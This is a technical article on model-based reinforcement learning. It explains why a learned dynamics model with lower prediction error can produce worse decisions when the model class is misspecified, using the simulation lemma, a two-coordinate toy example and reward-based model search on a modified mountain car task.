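# Why accurate next-state prediction can hurt decisions: model misspecification in model-based reinforcement learning

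## Learning a model of the environment and planning with it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns by acting. At each step, the agent takes an action, observes how its environment changes, and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the step. Over many steps, it learns to maximize its total reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model of the environment, which is a function that predicts the next situation from the current one and an action. The agent can use this model to compare the predicted consequences of actions before taking any of them.

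Engineers usually train the model to predict as accurately as possible, then judge the agent by the reward it collects. More accurate predictions often lead to more reward, but sometimes they don't, especially when the model is too simple to capture the environment or when much of what it has to predict is irrelevant to the task.

### States, actions and rewards

Cart-pole is a balancing task small enough to show every part of the problem. A pole is attached by an unmotorized hinge to a cart on a frictionless track, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. In the widely used version that the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documents, the state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, each of which starts at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05. At each step, the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force and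 earns a reward of 1. An episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. The OCaml package *fehu*, which reproduces the task with the same constants, sets a step at 0.02 seconds, so a perfect episode lasts ten seconds.

Researchers describe such tasks as Markov decision processes. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the gap between what models learn and what agents need, list the ingredients:

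- a set of states $s$ (in cart-pole, the four numbers) and a set of actions $a$ (the two pushes);
- the dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$;
- a distribution over starting states;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Cart-pole is Markov because its state includes the velocities. The positions alone don't determine whether the pole is swinging upright or falling over.

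A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. Its quality is its expected return, where the return is the total reward over a run, with later rewards discounted:

$$\text{return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward fifty steps away counts for about 0.6 of an immediate one, and the discounted return for keeping the pole up forever is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that return is only 10, because the agent gives almost no weight to rewards more than a few dozen steps away. Cart-pole experiments usually report the undiscounted sum of rewards, so the best possible score is 500.

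### Value functions and the Bellman update

An agent that looked only at the next reward would learn nothing in cart-pole, since both pushes always earn 1. The pushes differ in the future they lead to, which value functions measure. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The value functions of the best policy are $V^*$ and $Q^*$. An agent that knows $Q^*$ can solve the task by choosing the action with the highest $Q^*$ in every state.

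Values of neighbouring states depend on one another, and the Bellman update makes use of that. It recomputes a value as the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a).$$

Suppose the pole leans to the right and the agent's current estimates are as follows. A push to the right brings the cart back under the pole, into a state with value 60. A push to the left leads to a state from which the pole will fall after three more steps, with value $1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the update gives

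$$Q(s,\text{right}) = 1 + 0.99 \times 60 = 60.4, \qquad Q(s,\text{left}) = 1 + 0.99 \times 2.97 = 3.94,$$

and so $V(s) = 60.4$. The agent pushes right. It would still push right if the estimate of 60 were too high by 50, since for the choice only the ranking of the two numbers counts.

To evaluate a fixed policy instead of finding the best one, we replace the maximum in the update with an average over the policy's actions. Both versions converge under repeated sweeps over all states if a table stores a separate value for each state and action, because each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. However, both require the true dynamics $P$, which the agent does not know.

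### Fitting the model

Model-free methods avoid this problem by doing without $P$. They estimate the expectation in the Bellman update from transitions the agent has experienced, and they need a great many. Murphy's (2024) overview, *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an OpenAI robot hand whose controller needed 100 years of simulated experience to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Model-based methods replace $P$ with a learned model $\hat P$, in the hope of learning more from each transition.

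The basic procedure is a loop. The agent acts for a while and records the state, action, reward and next state of every transition. It fits the model to these records. A planner, which is any procedure that turns a model into actions, then uses the model to compute how the agent should behave. The agent acts on the result, collects new records and refits the model. Many authors, including Wei and colleagues, assume the reward function is known; otherwise the model must also predict the reward.

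Murphy warns that fitting the model once and planning once, though simpler, may produce a policy that leads to states for which the agent has no data, where the model's predictions are unreliable. In cart-pole, the first data come from more or less random pushes, under which the pole soon falls, so they include hardly any examples of the pole staying up for long. The agent can collect data on balancing only after it has begun to balance.

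There are two common criteria for the fit. The first is squared error. If the model is a function $f_\theta(s,a)$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, typically a neural network, training looks for the parameters that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert s'_i - f_\theta(s_i,a_i) \rVert^2$$

over the $N$ stored transitions. The second is likelihood. Here the model outputs a probability distribution over next states, and training maximises the probability that the distribution assigns to what really happened, or, more conveniently, the logarithm of it:

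$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat P_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i,a_i).$$

The two coincide in an important special case. Let the model's distribution be a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, centred on the prediction $f_\theta(s,a)$, with the same fixed variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the $d$ components of the state. The log-likelihood of one transition is then

$$\log \hat P_\theta(s' \mid s,a) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert s' - f_\theta(s,a) \rVert^2 - \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2).$$

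The last term does not contain $\theta$, and the first is the squared error times a negative constant. Maximizing the likelihood over $\theta$ therefore minimizes the squared error, so the maximum-likelihood model is the least-squares model.

Maximising likelihood is no longer equivalent to minimising squared error once the network also learns the variance. An error then lowers the likelihood less where the model predicts a wider spread. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) used both probabilistic networks that maximise likelihood and deterministic networks that minimise squared error on cart-pole. They also wrote the procedure as two separate optimisation problems. Training picks the parameters with the highest log-likelihood, without using the reward, and control picks the actions with the highest predicted reward.

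Either criterion selects the best model from a model class, which contains every model that a given architecture or set of equations can express. The class may not contain the true dynamics, in which case it is misspecified and even its best model is wrong.

### Planning by search

A planner can use the model afresh at each step. The agent observes the current state, searches through possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and picks the sequence with the most predicted reward. In model predictive control, the most common form of this, the agent carries out only the first action of the chosen sequence. Then, as *DynamAuction* (2026) describes the method, it plans again at the next decision step. With a planning horizon of $d$ further steps the search problem is

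$$\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+d}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[R(s_t,a_t) + R(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) + \dots + R(s_{t+d},a_{t+d}) + \hat V(s_{t+d+1})\big].$$

The term $\hat V$ estimates the reward earned after the horizon. It can matter a good deal in cart-pole, where ten steps last a fifth of a second. If the pole stays up that long under every sequence, the summed rewards are all equal, and the planner can rank the sequences only by $\hat V$.

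With two possible pushes at each of ten steps, there are $2^{10} = 1024$ sequences, few enough to try them all. With 25 steps there are more than 33 million, and when actions are continuous, such as the torque on a joint, trying every sequence is impossible. Random shooting, the simplest alternative, draws sequences at random and keeps the best. The cross-entropy method improves on this by sampling in rounds. In each round it draws a batch of sequences from a Gaussian distribution, scores them with the model, and refits the Gaussian to the highest scorers, so that later samples gather around sequences with high predicted reward. Lambert and colleagues used this planner in their experiments. Tree search is more common for board games and other tasks with discrete moves. It builds a tree of possible futures and spends most of its simulations on the branches that have looked best so far.

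The return also depends on the planner, even when the model is perfect. Murphy reproduces a small example with nine states in which two planners use the same, entirely correct model. The agent chooses up or down twice. Going up first leads with equal probability to one of two states, and a different second move earns 30 in each. A planner that must fix both moves in advance calculates an expected return of only 15 from going up, so it goes down for a certain 20. A planner that can choose the second move after seeing the state goes up and always gets 30.

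### Planning by training on predictions

Alternatively, the agent can use the model in the background to train a value function or a policy. It learns from the transitions that the model predicts, much as it would from real ones. When it acts, it only has to use the value function or policy it has already learned.

This idea goes back to Dyna, a family of agent designs that Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, introduced in 1990. In its simplest version the agent keeps a table of $Q$ values and a table of remembered outcomes, which is the model. After each real step it moves the corresponding value some way towards its Bellman target:

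$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right],$$

where the step size $\alpha$ sets how far. It records the outcome in the model. Then, before the next real step, it picks a number of earlier state–action pairs, looks up the reward and next state that the model predicts for them, and applies the same formula to each. One real step may thus bring fifty updates instead of one. Later systems replace the tables with neural networks. Two well-known ones are MBPO, from 2019, which trains its policy on predictions from a group of networks, and Dreamer, first published in 2020, which trains on imagined sequences in a compressed representation of its observations.

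Search is slow because it replans at every step, but it adapts easily because the agent can learn a model from data without rewards and then plan for any reward function it is given later. Background planning makes acting fast, but its result is specific to the reward used in training. A search planner discards its predictions after each step and starts again from the state it observes. In Dyna, which plans in the background, a wrong prediction enters the stored values and spreads to the values of other states until later updates correct it.

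### The other test tasks

Researchers in this field mostly test on a few simulated tasks, partly because they are convenient to use. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes a maintained software library that offers many of them through a common interface. Besides cart-pole, five other tasks recur in work on model accuracy.

- In mountain car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain the speed to climb out. The state is its position and velocity, and each step costs 1.
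- In pendulum, a motor too weak to lift a hanging rod directly must swing it up and hold it upright. The penalty grows with the angle from vertical, the speed and the effort.
- Hopper is a one-legged simulated robot with three motorised joints that earns reward for hopping forward without falling.
- HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged runner with six joints and a 17-number observation. It earns reward for speed, less a charge for effort.
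- Gridworlds are boards of squares on which the agent moves one square at a time towards a goal. They are small enough for exact calculation of every value, which makes them useful for checking theory.

Scores from different papers are not always comparable, even when the task has the same name. Lambert and colleagues use a 200-step expert run for cart-pole and count a return above 179 as expert, but a return of 180 would be poor in the 500-step version.

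### Prediction and decision

Models are usually trained for accuracy because of the intuition, described by Wei and colleagues, that better predictions should lead to better actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, warns that errors in a learned model are especially harmful when the model is used inside an optimisation. However, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, says that a useful model only needs to reproduce the details of the environment that matter for decisions.

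In cart-pole, a model with lower prediction error might lead to worse decisions. Suppose one model predicts everything correctly except the angle of the pole, which it always puts 0.05 radians too far to the right, for a squared error of 0.0025. A second model is wrong only about the position of the cart, which is always off by 0.1 units, for a squared error of 0.01. By the usual criterion, the first model is four times better. But its error is nearly 3 of the 12 degrees that the pole may tilt, while the second model's error is about 4 per cent of the distance from the centre of the track to the limit. A planner using the first model would keep correcting a lean that is not there, while a planner using the second would have trouble only near the ends of the track. Engineers often rescale each variable by its spread in the data before fitting, which changes how much each error counts, but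 the new weights do not depend on the reward either.

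## Why lower prediction error is expected to help, and where the argument fails

The case for training models to be accurate rests on three premises, which researchers seldom spell out:

1. If a model's errors are small enough, the values that a planner computes from it are nearly right.
2. The model class contains a model whose errors are that small.
3. Among imperfect models, one with less error brings more return.

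The first premise is a theorem. The second fails in many of the environments for which people want learned models. When it fails, the argument depends on the third, which simple counterexamples show is not true in general. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) says that researchers still widely treat lower prediction error as evidence of a better learned model, or world model.

### Small errors in the model mean small errors in value

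The theorem behind the first premise is the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh proved the original version in 2002 for an algorithm that records how often each action has led from each state to each other state, and uses these frequencies as its model. They needed to establish how many visits to a state make the frequencies accurate enough for planning. The lemma states that if every estimated probability and reward is within a certain tolerance of the truth, the model's estimate of any policy's return over $T$ steps is off by at most $\varepsilon$. The tolerance is of the order of $(\varepsilon/(NTG))^2$, where $N$ is the number of states and $G$ is the largest return possible in $T$ steps. This is very small, but the frequencies converge to the true probabilities, so a finite number of visits is enough.

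The version in common use today describes the model's errors with two numbers, each the worst case over all states and actions:

$$\varepsilon_r = \max_{s,a} \big|R(s,a) - \hat R(s,a)\big|, \qquad \varepsilon_p = \max_{s,a} \sum_{s'} \big|P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big|.$$

The sum in $\varepsilon_p$ is 0 when the two distributions agree and 2 when they don't overlap at all. Moving half a per cent of the probability from one next state to another makes it 0.01. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, and $\hat Q$ is the optimal $Q$ computed in the model, then

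$$\max_{s,a} \big|Q^*(s,a) - \hat Q(s,a)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\, \varepsilon_p\, r_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021), in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, prove this in a few lines. The derivation here follows theirs but groups the terms a little differently. $Q^*$ is unchanged by a Bellman update with the true dynamics, and $\hat Q$ by a Bellman update with the model. Subtracting one equation from the other, then adding and subtracting $\gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P\, V^*$, gives

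$$Q^* - \hat Q = (R - \hat R) \;+\; \gamma \sum_{s'} (P - \hat P)\, V^*(s') \;+\; \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P\, \big(V^*(s') - \hat V(s')\big).$$

Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between $Q^*$ and $\hat Q$ anywhere. The three parts on the right have the following limits.

- The reward part is at most $\varepsilon_r$, by definition.
- The last part is at most $\gamma\Delta$. It averages differences between $V^*$ and $\hat V$, each of which is a maximum over actions, and two maxima never differ by more than the largest difference between the numbers being compared.
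- For the middle part, note that $V^*$ lies between 0 and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Since $P$ and $\hat P$ both sum to 1, subtracting a constant from $V^*$ leaves the sum as it was. Subtract the midpoint, $r_{\max}/(2(1-\gamma))$, and what remains is never further from zero than that midpoint. The middle part is therefore at most $\gamma \varepsilon_p r_{\max}/(2(1-\gamma))$.

Together they give $\Delta \le \varepsilon_r + \gamma \varepsilon_p r_{\max}/(2(1-\gamma)) + \gamma\Delta$, and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma.

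Now take $\gamma = 0.99$, $r_{\max} = 1$, a perfect reward model and $\varepsilon_p = 0.01$:

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.01 \times 1}{2 \times (0.01)^2} = 49.5.$$

Values in this environment range from 0 to 100. If a model never misplaces more than half a per cent of the probability, the lemma still allows a value error of half that range. To reduce the bound to 1, $\varepsilon_p$ must be about 0.0002. Most of the amplification comes from the long horizon. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same $\varepsilon_p$ as before gives a bound of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 10. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the lemma multiplies transition error by the square of the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, so reward errors are much less serious. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of 0.01 adds only 1 to the bound.

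The lemma is also looser than it needs to be. Its proof allows the model to misplace fresh probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap after each step. For any fixed policy, with rewards between 0 and 1, they obtain

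$$\big|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)\big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_p/2)}.$$

With the numbers above, this bound is 33.1 instead of 49.5. No tighter bound is possible, because Lobel and Parr give a two-state example that reaches it. In the real environment, the agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, for a value of 100. In the model, it has a probability of 0.005 at each step of falling into a second state, which gives no reward and has no exit. The value in the model is 66.9, so an error of half a per cent per step lowers the value by about a third.

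How much return an agent loses because of an error in value depends on how it acts. The model's value estimate may be too high for the policy that is best in the model and too low for the policy that is actually best. These two errors add up, so Lobel and Parr conclude that an agent following the model's best policy falls short of the best possible return by at most twice the value error, here about 66 out of 100. This loss shrinks towards zero as the model's errors do, so accuracy is sufficient for good decisions, at least in the limit. The loss can reach zero before the errors do if the best action in every state beats the second-best by some margin, because the agent then makes no mistakes once all its $Q$ values are accurate to within half that margin.

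But training doesn't minimise $\varepsilon_p$, which covers every state and action, including those the agent has never tried. Wei and colleagues cite a version of the lemma that is closer to maximum-likelihood training. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over the states and actions that the data-collecting policy visits. A second term grows with the difference between that policy and the one whose return is being estimated. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards no larger than 1 in size, an average divergence of 0.00001 gives a bound of 44 on the error in return, even if the two policies are identical. The second term is seldom zero, because a planner usually looks for a policy better than the one that collected the data.

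Accuracy is not necessary for good decisions, though. In the derivation above, the transition error entered only through $\sum_{s'} (P-\hat P)\,V^*(s')$, the error in the expected value of the next state. Suppose an action always leads to one state, and the model always predicts another state of equal value. Then $\varepsilon_p$ is 2, as large as it can be, and every value is still correct. An exact identity in Jamieson's 2026 course slides on statistical reinforcement learning expresses the same fact for a fixed policy and a known reward:

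$$Q^\pi - \hat Q^\pi = \gamma\,(I - \gamma \hat P^\pi)^{-1} (P - \hat P)\,V^\pi.$$

The factor $(P-\hat P)V^\pi$ contains the error in expected next value for each state and action, and the inverse matrix sums these errors along the trajectories the model predicts. A prediction error that doesn't change the expected next value contributes nothing. For models trained to maximize return, Nikishin and colleagues bound the error in the Bellman update directly, and their bound contains $1/(1-\gamma)$ only to the first power.

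### When no model in the class is accurate

The lemma guarantees good decisions only if training can make the errors small. Training can do this in Kearns and Singh's setting because their model is a table with a separate entry for every transition, which can represent any dynamics. A neural network with few units, or a set of equations with a few adjustable constants, can represent only some dynamics. If the model class is misspecified, no setting of its parameters gives the right prediction for every state and action.

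In *Reinforcement Learning with Misspecified Model Classes* (2013), Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues explained that engineers may use a model class that doesn't contain the true dynamics because they don't know the form of those dynamics, or because they want a small model that needs less data. They studied, among other systems, a cart-pole in water. A motor moves one edge of a thin plate in a flowing channel, and the controller has to keep the plate pointing into the current. Nobody can write down the exact forces of the water on the plate, so any practical model of the system is wrong.

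*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) describes imperfect models as inevitable in problems of genuine interest. Models have since grown much larger, but Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, still call learned models inevitably imperfect, because their capacity is limited and because data and optimisation require money and time.

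A misspecified class may still be good enough, because the second premise requires only that some model in it has small errors. According to *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, earlier methods could guarantee good performance only by assuming that the class contains the real system. The paper's method finds a near-optimal policy without that assumption, provided that some model in the class achieves low error in training and that the agent has a good source of exploratory data. The low-error condition is a weaker form of the second premise.

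When the class is misspecified, training converges to the nearest model that the class can express. For maximum likelihood, "nearest" means having the smallest KL divergence from the truth,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, \hat P) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(s')}{\hat P(s')}\right],$$

which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The lecture notes Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) explain why. As data accumulate, the average log-likelihood of a model approaches a constant minus this divergence, so the parameters that maximise one minimise the other. The notes describe the result as a projection of the truth onto the model class. With fixed Gaussian noise, the nearest model is again the least-squares model.

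The lecture notes assume independent observations, but each transition an agent records starts where the last one ended. Shalizi's review of a monograph by the econometrician Halbert White describes the corresponding theory for dependent data. In that theory too, a misspecified model can do no better than converge to the best approximation.

The nearest model in a class depends on the data and the loss. Suppose the true next state is $s^2$ and the class contains only straight lines. If the recorded states are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the least-squares line is $s - \tfrac{1}{6}$. If they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, it is $3s - \tfrac{13}{6}$. Minimising the largest error instead of the average squared error gives $s - \tfrac{1}{8}$ on the first range. All three lines are wrong. With four times as many transitions, the fitted line is typically about half as far from the nearest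 line, but the nearest line is no closer to the curve. As an agent keeps learning, each new policy also changes the data it collects, and therefore which model is nearest.

### Choosing between wrong models

Once the second premise has failed, the case for accuracy depends on the third, that the best policy in the model closest to the truth will also perform well in the real world. Joseph and colleagues describe this as an implicit assumption of selecting a model this way. They point out that if the model class is misspecified, even unlimited data and computation don't guarantee that the model with the least prediction error leads to the best policy.

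The simulation lemma sets only an upper limit on the error in a model's value estimates, so it doesn't guarantee that lower prediction error leads to better decisions. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a model with $\varepsilon_p = 0.005$ can be wrong about values by at most 24.75, and a model with $\varepsilon_p = 0.01$ by at most 49.5. But the first model may be wrong by 15 in the states where the agent has to choose, while the second may have no error there.

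In a recent experiment, the third premise held for nearby goals but failed for distant ones. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reimplemented LeWorldModel, which predicts the next camera image in a compressed form, on a task in which a dot has to travel through two rooms joined by a door. Singh compared three trained versions of the model, using the same planner and the same fifty episodes. The goal was a position 25 or 100 frames later in a recorded episode. Singh measured prediction error relative to a baseline that assumes nothing moves.

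| Version | One-step error | Goals reached, 25 frames ahead | Goals reached, 100 frames ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goals reached, 100 frames ahead, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's first version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Version released by LeWorldModel's authors | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |

For nearby goals, the agent succeeded more often with models that had lower prediction error. For distant goals, the least accurate model worked best by a wide margin. When the agent had 50 steps, it ended further from the goal on average with either of the two more accurate models than with random actions, because it overshot. The evidence is limited because Singh used a single random seed throughout. The least accurate model also took one past frame as input, while the others took three, and this difference may explain the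 result instead of accuracy.

### An example with two coordinates

Misspecification alone can produce such a reversal, as a problem small enough to solve by hand demonstrates. The agent observes a quantity $z$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and chooses an action $a$, also $+1$ or $-1$. The next state has two coordinates,

$$x' = a, \qquad d' = 3z,$$

and the reward is $x'$. The best policy is to choose $a = +1$ every time, for a reward of 1. The observed $z$ and the coordinate $d'$ are distractors, since they have no effect on the reward. The training data come from random actions, so that $a$ and $z$ are independent and all four combinations are equally likely.

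The model is a linear network with one hidden unit. The unit combines $a$ and $z$ into a single number, which we can write as $h = a\cos\theta + z\sin\theta$, and the network predicts each coordinate as a multiple of $h$. For a given angle $\theta$, the least-squares multiples are $\cos\theta$ for $x'$ and $3\sin\theta$ for $d'$. The expected squared error is then

$$(1 - \cos^2\theta) + 9\,(1 - \sin^2\theta) = \sin^2\theta + 9\cos^2\theta.$$

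At $\theta = 0°$, the unit carries only $a$ and the error is 9. At $\theta = 90°$, it carries only $z$ and the error is 1. Every mixture of the two gives an error between 1 and 9, so the least-squares solution is $\theta = 90°$.

The selected model predicts $d'$ perfectly but predicts $x' = 0$ for both actions, so the planner rates both actions equally. If it guesses, it receives $+1$ half the time and $-1$ otherwise, for an average of 0. The model with $\theta = 0°$ always predicts 0 for $d'$, which is never right, and its error is nine times as large as the selected model's. But it predicts $x'$ perfectly, so the planner chooses $a = +1$ and receives a reward of 1 every time.

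More data would not help, since 1 and 9 are already exact averages over all four combinations. The simulation lemma does not distinguish between the two models. Each puts all its probability on a next state that never occurs, so $\varepsilon_p$ is 2 for both.

The example relies on an exact tie. At any angle other than 90°, the predicted $x'$ is slightly higher for $a = +1$, and a planner that compares the two predictions exactly will choose correctly. But this small advantage is unreliable in a less idealized problem. For instance, if $d'$ also had a random component, chance patterns in a finite dataset could give the effect of $a$ on the predicted $x'$ the wrong sign, and the planner would choose $-1$.

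Adding a second hidden unit removes the conflict. The network can then carry both $a$ and $z$, so the error falls to 0 and the agent earns 1. This is the basis of the reply that large networks make the whole problem disappear. Reducing the coefficient of $z$ from 3 to 0.5 also removes the conflict. With $d' = 0.5z$, a model that drops $x'$ still has an error of 1, but one that drops $d'$ has an error of only 0.25, so least squares keeps $x'$ and the agent earns 1. This is equivalent to measuring $d'$ in a unit six times as large, which changes the best-fitting model without changing the return from any action.

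Rescaling every coordinate to the same spread, as is usually done, doesn't solve the problem. In this example, the error is then 1 whichever coordinate the model keeps. If the state also includes a second sensor's reading of $z$, the model with the lowest error again keeps the distractor, because dropping $z$ now gives an error of 2 and dropping $a$ still gives an error of 1. Camera images contain thousands of such readings. Freed and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose model is usually trained to reproduce the leaves on nearby trees as accurately as the traffic lights, and the leaves may well cover more of the image.

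## What it costs to choose the best-fitting wrong model

In the example with one hidden unit, the model class contained a model that would have earned the agent the full reward, but least squares selected another one. Joseph and colleagues call this kind of loss learning bias, and they distinguish it from representational bias, the loss that even the best model in the class can't avoid. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the real environment, $\pi^*$ the best policy, $\pi_\theta$ the policy that the planner computes from the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\hat\theta$ the parameters that training selects. The agent's total loss is then

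$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\hat\theta}) = \underbrace{J(\pi^*) - \max_\theta J(\pi_\theta)}_{\text{representational bias}} + \underbrace{\max_\theta J(\pi_\theta) - J(\pi_{\hat\theta})}_{\text{learning bias}}.$$

In the earlier example, the representational bias is 0 and the learning bias is 1, which is the whole reward. Reducing representational bias requires changing the model class, usually by making it larger. Selecting the model differently can remove learning bias without changing the class.

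### Searching for the model with the highest return

In 2013, Joseph and colleagues proposed an algorithm called reward-based model search, which selects the model by return. Each setting of the parameters gives a model, from which the planner computes a policy, and each policy has a return. The algorithm looks for the setting with the highest return:

1. Fit the model by maximum likelihood and start from the result.
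2. Take one parameter and make two altered copies of the model, one with the parameter raised by a step $\delta$ and one with it lowered by $\delta$.
3. Compute the best policy for each of the three models.
4. Estimate from the logged data what each policy would earn in the real environment.
5. If an altered model does better than the current one, move to the better of the two and try the same parameter again. Otherwise, go on to the next parameter.
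6. After the last parameter, halve $\delta$ and start over, until $\delta$ falls below a set minimum.
7. Repeat the search from many random starting points, and keep the model with the highest estimated return.

The fourth step is the hard one, because the agent has never tried most of these policies. Trying each one on the real system would take far too long, and predicting their returns with the learned model would reintroduce the model's errors. Instead, the algorithm uses a method from *Model-free Monte Carlo–like policy evaluation* (Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, 2010) that estimates a policy's return from logged transitions alone.

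The method joins logged transitions into artificial episodes. Suppose the pole leans 2 degrees to the right and the policy pushes right. The method finds the logged transition closest to this state and action, say a push to the right at a lean of 2.1 degrees, after which the pole leaned 1.8 degrees. It adds the reward, continues from 1.8 degrees, and repeats until the episode reaches its full length, never using a transition twice. Joseph and colleagues average the returns of ten such episodes. The state jumps slightly where two transitions join, but each transition really happened, so the estimate includes effects that no model in the class can express.

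The denser the log, the smaller the jumps. For $p$ episodes of $T$ steps, Fonteneau and colleagues prove that the estimate is off by at most $C\alpha_{pT}$ on average, where $\alpha_k$ is the distance from the worst-covered combination of state and action to its $k$-th nearest logged transition, and

$$C = L_\rho \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \sum_{i=0}^{T-t-1} \big[L_f(1+L_\pi)\big]^i.$$

The constants $L_\rho$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ limit how fast the reward, the dynamics and the policy can change with their inputs. As the log becomes infinitely dense, $\alpha_{pT}$ shrinks to zero. Joseph and colleagues conclude that with such data and unlimited computation, their search finds the best model in the class and the learning bias is zero. For this to hold, the number of stitched episodes must also grow, because an average of ten remains noisy in a random environment.

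This guarantee assumes far denser data than any real log contains. With ten episodes of 500 steps, $\alpha$ is the distance to the 5,000th nearest transition, and it has to be small for every state and action, even those that no sensible policy would reach. The bound then multiplies $\alpha$ by $C$. The double sum in $C$ is 125,250 if $L_f(1+L_\pi)$ is exactly 1, and it grows exponentially with the length of the episode if $L_f(1+L_\pi)$ is above 1. Fonteneau and colleagues call their own bounds quite conservative. The bound also requires a smooth policy, but the policies in the experiments below switch abruptly between two pushes, so they have no finite $L_\pi$.

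Joseph and colleagues argue that, with limited data, a search starting from the maximum-likelihood model does no worse than that model in expectation. But any single search relies on one noisy set of estimates, and an error in them may well lead it to a worse model. Joseph and colleagues left a high-probability guarantee to future work.

### Mountain car with a rock and a second valley

Joseph and colleagues first tested the search on a mountain car task they had altered in three ways. In the standard task, the car's velocity changes at each step by $a + \theta_1\cos(\theta_2 x)$, where $x$ is the position, $a$ is the engine's push (0.001 in either direction) and the cosine term is the pull of the slope. The model class consisted of this equation with adjustable $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The real environment also had a rock on the way to the goal, which reduced the car's velocity by $c$,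 and a second valley on the left, away from the goal, where the slope pulled four times as hard. The car also started each episode from a slightly random position. The model class could not represent the rock, and it had only one $\theta_1$ for both valleys.

The training data were 2,500 episodes of random actions. Each step gives a reward of −1 and an episode lasts at most 500 steps, so a return of −500 means the car never reached the goal. Joseph and colleagues ran one version of the likelihood fit on all the data and another after removing the irrelevant data, which came from the left valley.

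| Rock strength $c$ | Likelihood fit | Likelihood fit, irrelevant data removed | Return-chosen model | True model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −500 | −98 | −100 | −98 |
| 0.005 | −500 | −182 | −123 | −123 |
| 0.01 | −500 | −500 | −116 | −107 |
| 0.02 | −500 | −500 | −181 | −143 |
| 0.03 | −500 | −500 | −241 | −154 |
| 0.04 | −500 | −500 | −481 | −156 |
| 0.05 | −500 | −500 | −500 | −500 |

Even without a rock, the second valley was enough to ruin the ordinary likelihood fit. A good policy never enters that valley, but the transitions recorded there shifted the estimate of $\theta_1$ away from the value that suits the right valley. Removing those transitions solved the problem when there was no rock, but it no longer worked at a rock strength of 0.01, where the true model still scored −107. It also requires knowing in advance which data are irrelevant, which Joseph and colleagues consider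 extremely difficult in a system such as the pole in water.

At 0.005, the return-chosen model did as well as the true one, so the representational bias was practically zero. No model in the class contains a rock, but one that exaggerates the pull of the slope, for example, might lead the planner to build up more speed before the climb, which gets the car past the rock. At 0.04, the return-chosen model earned 325 less than the true model. The experiment doesn't show whether the search missed a much better model or the class didn't contain one.

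Joseph and colleagues also varied the amount of data, keeping the rock strength at 0.005. The model fitted by maximum likelihood without the irrelevant data had a return between −174 and −181, whether it had 50 episodes or 5,000. The model chosen for its return did worse with 50 episodes, at −285, but better with 500, at −135. They also used maximum likelihood to fit a 125,000-cell table, fine enough to represent the rock and both valleys. Its return was −468 with 500 episodes, and it matched the return-chosen model only at about 5,000.

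### Cart-pole in a downward wind

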